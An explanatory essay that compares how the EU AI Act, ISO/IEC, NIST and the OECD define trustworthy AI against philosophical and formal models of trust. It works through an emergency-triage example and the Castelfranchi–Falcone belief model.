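# Do policy definitions of trustworthy AI match any formal model of trust?

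## What trust, trustworthiness and reliance mean

Governments and standards bodies call artificial intelligence "trustworthy" when it has certain qualities, usually a list that includes safety, transparency and fairness. Trust is also an old subject of research. Philosophers, cognitive scientists, statisticians and game theorists have built explicit accounts of what it is to trust and what it takes to deserve trust, some of them precise enough to run on a computer. Checking whether the policy definitions match any of these accounts requires distinguishing trust, trustworthiness and reliance, which people tend to use interchangeably in everyday speech.

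### An attitude, a property and an action

Trust is an attitude in which one party (the trustor) expects a person, organisation or system (the trustee) to do something, and accepts the harm that follows if it does not. Trustworthiness is the trustee's property of deserving trust for a given task, whether or not anyone trusts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also separates the attitude from the property. In the public talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls trust "the response" and trustworthiness "what we have to judge."

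On Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, people rely on an event when they plan on the supposition that it will happen, even if they have doubts. People rely on alarm clocks in this way. The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that when the clock breaks, they feel disappointed but not betrayed.

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the other two. Someone who likes and believes a fraudster trusts him, even though he is not trustworthy and even if they never give him any money. An honest mechanic who has just moved to town is trustworthy before anyone there trusts her or brings her a car. A traveller who crosses a rotten bridge because there is no other way home relies on it but does not trust it, and has no good reason to.

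Most philosophers would object to the fraudster case, because they treat trust as a kind of reliance with some extra factor added. Research on people who take advice from AI separates the two more sharply, because experimenters can observe reliance but have to ask people about their trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as the user's subjective perception of a system, and reliance as what the user does with each piece of advice, such as accepting or rejecting it.

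Philosophers have long disagreed about what, if anything, trust adds to reliance, and the answer decides whether a machine can be trusted at all. On "risk-assessment" views, trust adds nothing, because trusting people means judging the risk of relying on them to be low and relying on them for that reason, whatever their motives. Baier thought that a trustor also counts on the other's goodwill. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. She may feed you for months, but she never committed to doing so, so you have no ground for feeling betrayed on the day there are no leftovers. You would have one if the two of you had planned to eat together. A scoring program has neither goodwill nor commitments, so neither account lets people trust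 it. Karen Jones likewise held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial".

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) raise a related objection to AI policy specifically. They argue that designing "trustworthy" systems moves trust from people to artefacts and can hide the responsibility of the people and institutions behind them. In their view, trustworthiness is a relation that people experience, and a system cannot acquire it by meeting standards.

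The definition of trust given above, an expectation plus accepted harm, is thin enough to cover a machine. A thicker definition would rule out a match with the policy texts from the start. But Jones argues in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that trust is the fitting response to trustworthiness, so a thin account of trust needs a thin account of trustworthiness. If trustworthiness requires integrity and trust is only the expectation of a good outcome, then trust responds to reliability but not to integrity. European policy usage is open to this problem because, as *Update Opacity* (2026) explains, it includes accountability, privacy and human oversight as well as reliable performance. A user who simply expects the system to work is not responding to most of these requirements.

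### A hospital example

A hospital's emergency department might use an AI tool for triage, which means sorting arriving patients by urgency. The EU AI Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk uses. The failure to worry about is undertriage, in which the tool classes an urgent patient as not urgent and the patient waits.

Human triage already fails in this way. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 patients at 21 Californian emergency departments who turned out to have bleeding around the brain, a torn aorta or a severe form of heart attack. Nurses had sorted the patients on a five-level scale and, by the study's criteria, undertriaged 36.7% of them. Among patients with a torn aorta, those who were undertriaged waited an estimated 46 minutes for a doctor to order a chest scan, against 37 for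 the rest, and spent about an hour longer in the department. Undertriaged heart-attack patients lost almost no time. The researchers think this is probably because every department gave suspected cases a rapid electrocardiogram, whatever their triage level, so the delay from undertriage depended on the department's other procedures.

An AI triage tool usually produces a risk score, and someone must choose the score above which a patient counts as urgent. A lower threshold misses fewer urgent patients but raises more false alarms. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates this trade-off, in an exploratory scenario, at 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. The review also pooled four studies of adult patients and found that AI models discriminate well, with an AUC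 of 0.874. Given one patient who became critically ill and one who did not, a model scores the sicker patient higher about 87% of the time. The review cautions that the AUC does not show how a tool performs at the threshold a hospital would use, or that the tool is ready for use.

A nurse in this department may trust a tool that regularly misses torn aortas. Another nurse may distrust the tool but follow its ranking because the hospital's protocol requires it, which is reliance without trust. The waiting patient also depends on the tool, perhaps without knowing it exists.

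### Who trusts whom, to do what, and where

Most philosophers treat trust as a relation with at least three places, so "the nurse trusts the tool" is incomplete. Russell Hardin wrote the relation as "A trusts B to do X". For example, you might trust your neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Baier fills the third place with the valued thing that A leaves in B's care, and later writers fill it with a domain of activity.

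For AI it helps to add a fourth place, the context C. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes trust as a judgement that depends on context, not a fixed property of a system, and starts by identifying the trustor and the trustee. A coding agent's output may go to a developer who can inspect and reject it, to another AI agent that takes it as input with little checking, or to an organisation that has to keep working with it in a shared repository. The trustor and the risk differ in each case, even though the agent is the same. In full, the hospital example might read: the night nurse (A) trusts the triage tool (B) to class every patient with a torn aorta as urgent (X), among adults arriving at this department (C). This trust may be reasonable for adults but unreasonable for children.

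A few philosophers deny that trust requires a task. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers with no task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love, since hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for some particular thing about her. Hawley's account could still explain general trust in terms of trust to do specific tasks, as reliance on someone to fulfil whatever commitments she has. The dispute matters for trust in mothers and friends, but much less for trust in a triage tool, which the hospital bought to do a task.

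"Trustworthy AI" names only B, the trusted party. This is not necessarily a flaw, because the other details can be given elsewhere, just as a buyer can look up the depth and duration for which a "waterproof" watch is rated. The same could be done for AI. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) draws on an account by Andrea Ferrario in which a system deserves trust if it upholds a set of commitments determined by its intended function. A "trustworthiness profile" records the requirements for that use and context. It therefore matters whether a policy text states elsewhere the parts of the trust relation that the phrase "trustworthy AI" omits.

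### What makes a model of trust formal

The models fall into three broad families. Socio-cognitive models treat trust as a set of beliefs and goals in the trustor's mind, chiefly the belief that the trustee is able and willing to do the task. A closely related model, built for AI, defines trust as the trustor's expectation that the system will keep a stated contract. Probabilistic models treat trust as an estimate of how likely the trustee is to perform, which the trustor revises as evidence arrives. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) places the reputation systems of online services in this family. Game-theoretic models treat trust as a move in a game where each party has options and payoffs, and whether trusting makes sense depends on what the trustee would gain by abusing that trust.

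A model is formal if it has named variables and a rule that derives a conclusion from their values, which even a rich theory can lack. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) says that an established cognitive theory of trust has intuitive definitions but "lacks rigorous semantics". The paper restates the theory's ideas in a logic of probability and time, so that an algorithm can check whether a statement about trust holds in a model of the system.

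A very small formal model shows what the rules do. Pezlar (2026), in *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, writes φ for a verified statement, for instance that a program meets its specification, and Tφ for trust in that statement. Two rules govern T:

- Grounding: from φ, conclude Tφ.
- Propagation: from Tφ, together with a derivation of Tψ that assumes φ, conclude Tψ.

Let φ be the statement that the triage tool classes patients with a torn aorta as urgent. The hospital tests the tool and verifies φ, so by the grounding rule it may trust φ, written Tφ. Now suppose that a second program reserves beds using the tool's output, and that the hospital could trust this program (ψ) if φ held. By the propagation rule, the hospital may trust the bed program without rechecking the original test records. Pezlar deliberately includes no rule that leads from Tφ back to φ, because such a rule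 would make the two equivalent. Trust would then be the same as verification, and a trusted program could never fail.

It is a theorem of this logic that someone who trusts φ and trusts ψ also trusts the two together. This fits definitions of trustworthiness that list separate characteristics, but it need not hold in a probabilistic model. Suppose that a trustor requires a probability of at least 0.9, and that the triage tool has a 0.9 chance of being accurate enough and, independently, a 0.9 chance of being fair enough. The tool meets the threshold for each characteristic but not for the two together, because the chance that it is both accurate enough and fair enough is 0.81. Whether a tool that passes every item on a list deserves trust as a whole therefore depends on the model.

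Pezlar's T also has only one place. Although the model is fully formal, it represents what someone trusts a program to do, but not who trusts it or where. An earlier logic by Munindar Singh, which Pezlar cites, uses an operator with four places.

### The test for a match

A policy definition matches a formal model of trust if it supplies values for all the model's variables and the model's conclusion follows from them. It matches partly if it supplies only some of the values.

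A simple model of trust might have three variables: the task, the success rate that the trustor requires, and the rate that the tool achieves in tests. The tool deserves trust for the task if the achieved rate is at least the required rate. A regulation might require a triage tool to classify 95% of urgent patients as urgent, in a test on 1,000 such patients at the hospital that will use it. This would match the model completely, because the regulation specifies the task and the required rate, and the test provides the achieved rate. A regulation that required only an "accurate and safe" triage tool would specify the task but neither rate.

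A text can match a formal model of trust without using the model's vocabulary. A law that matches no such model is not necessarily bad, since it may still prevent a good deal of harm.

### How researchers define trustworthiness

AI research has no agreed definition of trustworthiness that policy writers could have copied. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two leading AI ethics conferences. They screened 235 articles that use the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 that help to explain or measure it.

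The definitions fell into seven themes. Six concern transparency; benchmarks, audits and compliance; whether people perceive the system as humanlike; fairness and respect for what the user intends; the system's wider effects on society and the regulation around it; and whether its technical robustness justifies relying on it. The seventh covers papers that borrow a definition, either from a standards body or from organisational psychology, where a well-known model lists ability, benevolence and integrity. The themes describe different things, since robustness is a property of the system, a humanlike impression is in the user's mind, and regulation is outside both.

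The reviewers also checked the papers for the characteristics listed in an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency came up in 21 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety and reliability in only 3 each. Part of this spread arises because the reviewers included papers in which trustworthiness was a side theme.

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the field confuses measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some researchers used questionnaires or counted how often people followed the AI's answer, which captures trust or reliance. Others computed error rates, which describe the system. In 34 of the 43 papers, Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit attempt at verification or validation, which means confirming with objective evidence that a system has the qualities in question. The papers were clearer about whose trust was at stake: users of a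 particular system in 20, citizens in 12, and developers, designers, practitioners or public administrators in the rest.

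## How laws, frameworks and standards define trustworthy AI

Researchers had not settled on a definition of trustworthy AI, so policy writers made their own. The most prominent definitions come from the European Union, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The EU's AI Act is the only one of their texts that is binding law.

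### The European guidelines and the AI Act

The European usage goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed to advise it. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the group said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. Robustness is meant to be social as well as technical because, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes in its summary, AI can cause harm even when the people behind it mean well.

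The group then made these components more concrete in stages, which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* traces. It named four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning roughly that people can find out what a system does and why. It translated the principles into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that a nurse can overrule the triage tool
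- technical robustness and safety, which includes security against attack
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, which includes explaining the system's outputs
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, which includes audits and redress for people whom the system harms

These requirements are of different kinds. Testing can measure how robust a triage tool is, but accountability depends on the hospital and the supplier, and the well-being of society depends on many things besides the tool.

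One purpose of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (*Article 1*). Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, counted more than 20 uses of "trustworthy" and related words in the Act.

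None of those uses is a definition. Article 3, the Act's list of definitions, had 68 entries when the Act passed. It defines "risk", "safety component" and "floating-point operation", but not "trustworthy", "trustworthiness" or "trust". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, narrowing the definition of "safety component" and adding definitions for companies of different sizes. Its first recital repeats the aim of promoting trustworthy AI but does not explain the term.

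The Act refers to the guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs where EU legislators give their reasons. Under *Recital 7*, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. *Recital 27* lists the seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". This is a demotion, since the experts had called them requirements and used "principles" only for the four more abstract ideas. In *Recital 165*, legislators encourage providers of AI that is not high-risk to adopt some of the high-risk rules voluntarily, which they expect may increase the uptake of "ethical and trustworthy AI".

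The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most other provisions in August 2026. The rules for listed high-risk uses, which include emergency triage, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year after the original deadline for the whole Act.

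### The ISO/IEC vocabulary

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022), a technical specification for information technology in general, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Four notes expand on the definition. Which characteristics apply and need verification depends on the sector, product, data and technology. The notes give fifteen examples, including accuracy, reliability, safety, privacy and transparency. Services, data and organisations can be trustworthy, as well as products. Verifiability includes being able to measure something and to demonstrate it with objective evidence.

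The fifteen characteristics are only examples, so fairness and explainability may still count even though they aren't listed. Under this definition, a triage tool has to be fair only if some stakeholder expects it to be, although patients and regulators probably would expect it.

The drafters took most of their supporting definitions from older standards and changed some of them. An earlier software standard defined safety as an "expectation that a system" will not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The drafters made it a "property of a system" instead, so safety no longer depends on what anyone expects. They did not make the same change to trustworthiness, and its definition still depends on expectations.

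Some of the neighbouring definitions are more complete than the one-line definition of trustworthiness, which mentions only stakeholders and their expectations and leaves context to a note. Usability concerns specified users pursuing specified goals in a specified context, and one of the two definitions of reliability concerns performance over a given time under given conditions. These details are close to those needed to complete "A trusts B to do X in context C".

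ISO and IEC also defined trust itself, in a 2020 technical report, as the "degree to which a user or other stakeholder has confidence" that a product or system will behave as intended. Jonghong Jeon's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page from around 2022 for the committee on AI standards, reproduces the definition. Trust in this sense is an attitude of the trustor, and it comes in degrees. The definition does not require the trustor to accept harm if the system fails, so someone with nothing at stake could still trust a system.

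The two ISO/IEC definitions also differ in that trust concerns what somebody intended, while trustworthiness concerns what stakeholders expect. Suppose a supplier designs a triage tool to predict which patients will die within a day, but the nurses expect it to find everyone who needs treatment within the hour. A nurse may be fully and rightly confident that the tool does what its supplier intended, and so trust it. The tool is still not trustworthy, because it doesn't meet the nurses' expectations. Jeon's page marks the definition of trust as an early working version, since deprecated, and shows no replacement in the committee's other standards.

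### NIST and the OECD

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST calls one of them, "valid and reliable", a necessary condition of trustworthiness and treats it as the base for the others. The other six are safe; secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced; explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

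NIST's diagram presents only validity and reliability as necessary conditions for trustworthiness. A triage tool that is not valid therefore cannot be trustworthy, however secure it is, but a valid one may still be untrustworthy. In the accompanying text, NIST also writes that trustworthy AI "depends upon accountability" and that accountability presupposes transparency. Taken literally, this makes accountability and transparency necessary as well. NIST does not give a set of conditions that would be sufficient.

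NIST uses ISO's definition of validation, which is confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Validity therefore depends on the task, and a tool can be valid for adults with chest pain but invalid for children with fever. The definition also makes testing part of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's definition of trustworthiness requires only that someone could verify the system, whereas validation requires that someone has done so. On a strict reading, an excellent tool that nobody has tested is not yet trustworthy under NIST's framework. According to its website, NIST is still revising the framework.

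The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019, cover inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. In 2024 the OECD revised the second principle to name privacy alongside fairness, and the robustness principle to include ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles are addressed to "AI actors", the organisations and people who build, deploy or operate AI, so they describe what people should do at least as much as what a system should be like.

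*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) compares the European, OECD and NIST lists and finds that they converge on nine characteristics: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and transparency. The first six rows below follow that comparison. The last two rows and the ISO/IEC column come directly from the texts.

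| Quality | EU expert group (2019) | OECD (2019 version) | NIST (2023) | ISO/IEC (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, quality |
| Safety and security | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safe; secure and resilient | Safety, security, resilience |
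| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Part of human-centred values | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
| Openness | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent | Transparency |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Human-centred values and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Not among the examples |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
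| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate heading | No separate heading | Controllability |
| Effects on society | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No separate heading | Not among the examples |

### What follows from each kind of definition

The expert group, NIST and the OECD define trustworthy AI mainly by listing characteristics. ISO/IEC defines it by whether the system meets expectations. The AI Act doesn't define it, but some scholars read its rules as implying that a system is trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. These definitions differ in logical form, and the same triage tool can meet one but not another.

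The characteristics listed in a definition of trustworthy AI may be necessary, so that a tool lacking any one of them is not trustworthy. They may be jointly sufficient, so that a tool with all of them is trustworthy. Or they may be examples, in which case having them all doesn't establish that a tool is trustworthy. ISO/IEC explicitly presents its characteristics as examples, and NIST marks one of its seven as necessary. The expert group's word "requirements" suggests that all seven of its items are necessary, but the group also expected developers to trade some of them off against each other.

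Lists also describe the trusted system but not who trusts it, or what they trust it to do. Suppose a hospital replaces its triage tool with one that is equally accurate but uses far more electricity. The new tool is worse by the European list, which includes environmental well-being, but a nurse who trusts the tool to spot torn aortas has as much reason to trust it as before. The three bodies do recognise that the importance of each characteristic varies with context, but this means a list cannot be used to judge a system until someone has described the context and decided what matters in it.

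Under the ISO/IEC wording, lowering expectations can make a system trustworthy. Let *a* be the share of urgent patients that the triage tool classes as urgent, and let *e* be the share that the stakeholders expect. Leaving verification aside, the tool is trustworthy if *a* ≥ *e*. If *a* is 0.90 and the hospital expects 0.95, the tool is not trustworthy. If the hospital lowers its expectation to 0.85, the tool becomes trustworthy, although it misses as many patients as before. If stakeholders expect nothing, any tool is trustworthy. Conversely, a supplier who oversells a tool makes it less trustworthy by raising *e*.

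The ISO/IEC wording reduces different claims about a tool to one statement, "the tool is trustworthy", whose truth changes with stakeholders' expectations. This can reasonably be defended, because the hospital is not the only stakeholder, and patients and regulators will not expect less because a manager has written a memo. Everyday trustworthiness is also relative to a task, since more people are trustworthy with a houseplant than with a child. But a statement about trust can include the task. "Trustworthy to catch 85% of urgent patients" and "trustworthy to catch 95%" are two statements, and a change in the hospital's expectations affects the truth of neither.

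Counting more stakeholders creates a different problem. Nurses may expect few false alarms, while patients may expect the tool to miss nobody. Lowering the threshold for urgency reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so no setting may satisfy both groups. In that case, no available tool is trustworthy if every expectation counts. Otherwise, somebody has to choose which expectations count, and the definition contains no rule for choosing.

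If trustworthiness is defined by acceptable risk, a triage tool that simply repeats the nurse's rating would count as trustworthy because it adds almost no risk, though nobody could trust it to find a torn aorta that the nurse had missed. Risk also depends on where a tool is used. In the Californian study, the departments' rapid electrocardiograms probably spared undertriaged heart-attack patients a delay. An AI tool that undertriaged such patients would be less risky, and so count as more trustworthy, in those departments than in a hospital without the procedure, even though the tool is the same.

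Even so, this form has a counterpart in philosophy, the risk-assessment views of trust. On those views, the person who trusts also judges the risk, whereas under a regulation someone else may judge it.

### The charge against the AI Act

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) base their criticism of the Act on the claim that the Commission conflated the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks.

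Their evidence comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, in which the Commission wanted high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment (a procedure that shows a product meets the law's requirements) to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". The requirements were supposed to keep out "unacceptable risks", and any remaining risk had to be "acceptable". Under these passages, a system counts as trustworthy once someone has judged its risks acceptable. Laux and colleagues find the same vocabulary in the 2019 guidelines, where the expert group asked developers whether they could measure if their system was making "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". The group did limit such judgements by recognising that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that a system that would violate them should not go ahead in that form.

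Laux and colleagues object most to the proposal leaving it mainly to developers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. That is a question of values, and developers have a commercial interest in the answer. For many high-risk systems, they could choose to run the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside auditor. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and public authorities, but none for the people about whom a system makes decisions. In the hospital, the supplier would decide what risk of undertriage is acceptable, and patients would have no say.

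Trust in institutions and acceptance of a technology's risks are correlated in surveys, but the studies that Laux and colleagues cite differ on which causes which. If trust in the regulator leads people to accept the risks, then citizens must already trust the AI Act before it can make them more willing to use AI. If acceptance comes first, then citizens' own view of the risks matters, and it may be very different from that of the experts who carry out the assessments. In either case, an expert's finding that a risk is acceptable cannot substitute for the public's trust.

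They also object to drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk before a system goes on sale, because this makes trustworthiness look like a fixed property that a system either has or lacks. In their view, trustworthiness has to be established and maintained over time, through repeated checks, communication and accountability.

The final Act addresses some of these objections. It gives people a right to complain to an authority and, for many high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation, so the law now includes those affected by a system. The objection about timing is even weaker, because providers must keep monitoring a high-risk system after it goes on sale and need a new conformity assessment if they modify it substantially. The objection about who judges holds up better. Under Article 9, providers still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable as part of their own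 risk management, and the recitals still present conformity assessment as the way to achieve a high level of trustworthiness.

### Whether the word only states an aim

A defender of the Act can reply that Laux and colleagues treat a statement of purpose as a definition. "Trustworthy" appears in the first paragraph of Article 1, which gives the Act's purposes. The second paragraph lists the rules, prohibitions and requirements meant to achieve them. Recital 27 separates the binding, risk-based rules from the non-binding principles. A provider breaks the law by failing a specific duty, for instance on documentation or human oversight, and no authority can fine a company merely for being untrustworthy. On this reading, the Act does not equate trustworthiness with acceptable risk, because it regulates risk and includes trustworthiness only as an aim.

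Ho and Caals come close to this view. They describe the Act's requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness", things an authority can check in place of trustworthiness itself. They see trustworthiness as belonging to the whole arrangement of providers, users and regulators, so no single quality of a system amounts to it. They also expect the standard proxies to be inadequate in real-world testing and in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision. Systems in these settings need different proxies, which the participants have to work out together.

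Their own discussion of healthcare shows why a proxy can fail. A hospital may be reliable on paper, with up-to-date procedures that cover every foreseeable need. A patient may still not trust it because she doubts that the staff care about patients or will follow the procedures faithfully. An AI supplier could likewise meet every documentation requirement but lack the qualities the documents are meant to show.

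The reply is sound as an account of legal effect, but it fits less well with what the Commission tells the public. On its *AI Act* page, the Commission writes that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". This claim about results holds only if complying with the duties makes AI deserve trust. Even the stated aim concerns the AI more than the people who are supposed to trust it. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, whether between people or in institutions.

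If we accept the reply that "trustworthy" is only an aim, we would also look for a match with a formal model in the duties rather than in the word. The word doesn't set values for any model's variables, so any task, required level of performance or rule for combining evidence has to come from the duties.

### One label for several ideas

Researchers at George Washington University doubt that better drafting would produce an agreed definition. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among the heads of the university's interdisciplinary institutes, treats trust as a "boundary object". The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer introduced this term in 1989 for something that several groups share but interpret differently, which lets them work together without agreeing on what it means.

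The paper distinguishes four worldviews. Technocrats treat trust as something to measure. The relational view ties it to agency and a social contract. Critical scholars consider trust in relation to power, and would presumably ask who gains when the public trusts a system. Pragmatists associate trust with "pedestrian verification", which suggests everyday checking. The paper argues that "trustworthy AI" lacks a definition because these groups disagree about what trust is, and that a rigorous framework must acknowledge the contradictions between them. Its evidence is a discussion at one university, which can show that the four views exist but not how common each is among the people who write or apply policy.

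The policy texts do contain words like this, such as accountability, which is on all four lists. When ISO/IEC apply the word to systems, it means that one can trace every action to the entity that performed it, which a good log makes possible. When they apply it to governance, it means that a person or organisation must answer for what it does. The European expert group's version adds redress. A triage tool with perfect logs would be accountable in the first sense even if the family of a patient who died waiting had nobody to complain to. The convergence that Kennedy-Mayo and Gord found is therefore partly an agreement on vocabulary, and they also describe how differently people interpret the related principles of AI ethics.

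This vagueness makes it easier for governments, companies and campaigners to sign the same declaration in favour of trustworthy AI. They might not sign one that specified whose expectations count or how much risk is acceptable. But an auditor has to answer those questions to pass or fail a particular triage tool.

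## Trust as a belief about ability and willingness

An auditor who has to pass or fail a triage tool could start by working out what the nurse would have to believe for her trust in the tool to make sense. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone (2000) model trust in this way, as a set of beliefs and goals in the trustor's mind that can lead the trustor to hand over a task. They meant the model to cover software agents as well as people, and they wrote parts of it as formulas.

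### The beliefs behind trust

In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi give the trust relation five parts: a trustor, a trustee, a task, a context and a goal of the trustor's. The first four appear in the hospital example, where the night nurse trusts the triage tool to class patients with a torn aorta as urgent. Her goal is for these patients to see a doctor in time. The tool can do its task without her goal being met, for example if it classes a patient correctly but every doctor is busy. In this model, someone without goals cannot trust, because nothing the trustee did would matter to them.

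The nurse's trust in the tool rests on several beliefs:

- Competence: the tool is able to recognise a torn aorta.
- Disposition: it will actually do so when such a patient arrives.
- Dependence: she needs the tool to reach her goal, or at least does better with it than without it.
- Fulfilment: the patient will in fact be seen in time, thanks to the tool.

If the trustee is a person, Castelfranchi and Falcone add three more beliefs. A nurse who asks a colleague to watch a patient believes that he intends to do it (willingness), that he will not change his mind halfway (persistence) and that he knows he can do it (self-confidence). Competence and willingness vary independently, since the colleague may be keen but untrained, or an excellent nurse who leaves the patient unattended.

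Trust also depends on circumstances outside the trustee, which Castelfranchi and Falcone group under opportunity. The tool cannot recognise anything if nobody enters the patient's blood pressure or the network is down. They distinguish trust *in* the trustee, which covers competence and disposition, from trust *that* things will turn out well, which also covers the circumstances. A safe environment can partly make up for lower trust in the trustee. The rapid electrocardiograms in the Californian departments made the environment safer in this sense.

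### From beliefs to a decision

How much the nurse trusts the tool depends on how sure she is of these beliefs. In the 2000 paper, the degree of trust *D* is a product:

*D* = *o* × *a* × *w*

Each variable measures, from 0 to 1, how credible she finds a belief about the tool: *o* that it will have the opportunity to do the task, *a* that it has the ability, and *w* that it will do it. For a trustee with intentions, *w* is the credibility that the trustee intends to do the task multiplied by the credibility that it will persist. Multiplying assumes that the beliefs are independent.

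Suppose the nurse puts the tool's ability at 0.95, its opportunity at 0.90 and its disposition at 0.98. Then *D* is about 0.84. On a short-staffed night, her colleagues skip some of the measurements and *o* falls to 0.75, which lowers *D* to about 0.70. Falcone and Castelfranchi add a threshold that *D* must exceed. For simplicity, they let it depend only on the trustor's character, so a prudent nurse has a higher threshold than a reckless one. If our nurse's threshold is 0.80, she delegates the sorting to the tool on the normal night but not on the short-staffed one.

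A threshold alone does not account for the stakes. In the 2000 paper, the trustor should delegate when the risk she accepts in case of failure is smaller than the benefit she expects from success. One way to write this is (1 − *D*) × *L* < *D* × *U*, where *L* is the loss from a failure and *U* the gain from a success. At a *D* of 0.84, the nurse should delegate only if the loss from a missed patient is at most about five times the gain from a correct warning. At 0.70, the limit is a little over two times. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that a full equation would also include the alternatives to delegating. The alternative here is the nurses' own judgement, and nurses in the Californian study undertriaged more than a third of the high-risk patients.

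The model has a separate limit for "acceptable damage". A trustor will not risk a loss above this limit, however unlikely the loss is and however much she stands to gain. A nurse might let the tool rank patients with sprains and fevers but examine everyone with sudden, tearing chest pain herself.

Equal degrees of trust can also have different causes. A tool with an ability of 0.95 and an opportunity of 0.75 gets the same *D* as one with an ability of 0.75 and an opportunity of 0.95. The hospital can raise the first tool's opportunity by improving its data entry, but only the supplier can raise the second tool's ability. Some trustors would accept one tool and refuse the other, even though *D* is the same. This is one of Castelfranchi and Falcone's reasons for denying that trust is just a probability.

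Trust is rational in their sense when the beliefs rest on good evidence and the degree of trust is high enough for the risk. They call the part of trust without evidence "faith". But gathering evidence takes money and time, so a trustor can collect too much. A hospital should stop testing when another week of tests would take more money and time than the improvement in the decision is worth. An overly cautious trustor also checks too often, or writes instructions so detailed that the trustee cannot use its competence.

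Multiplying the beliefs is the weakest part of the model. The nurse's beliefs are not really independent, because a tool that copes well with missing data needs less opportunity. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi require only that trust never falls when one of the beliefs grows stronger, which leaves many possible rules. If the nurse's threshold were 0.85, she would not delegate under the product rule, which gives 0.84, but she would if she went by her weakest belief, which is 0.90. A policy text that supplied every value in the model would therefore not settle whether to trust the tool unless it also fixed the rule for combining them.

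*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* uses separate logical operators for trust in competence and trust in disposition. Agents revise both kinds of trust as they interact, and these revisions can change what they intend to do.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The best-known model from organisational psychology has fewer parts. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published it in 1995, after surveying the research on trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) gives their definition of trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not she can monitor or control that party.

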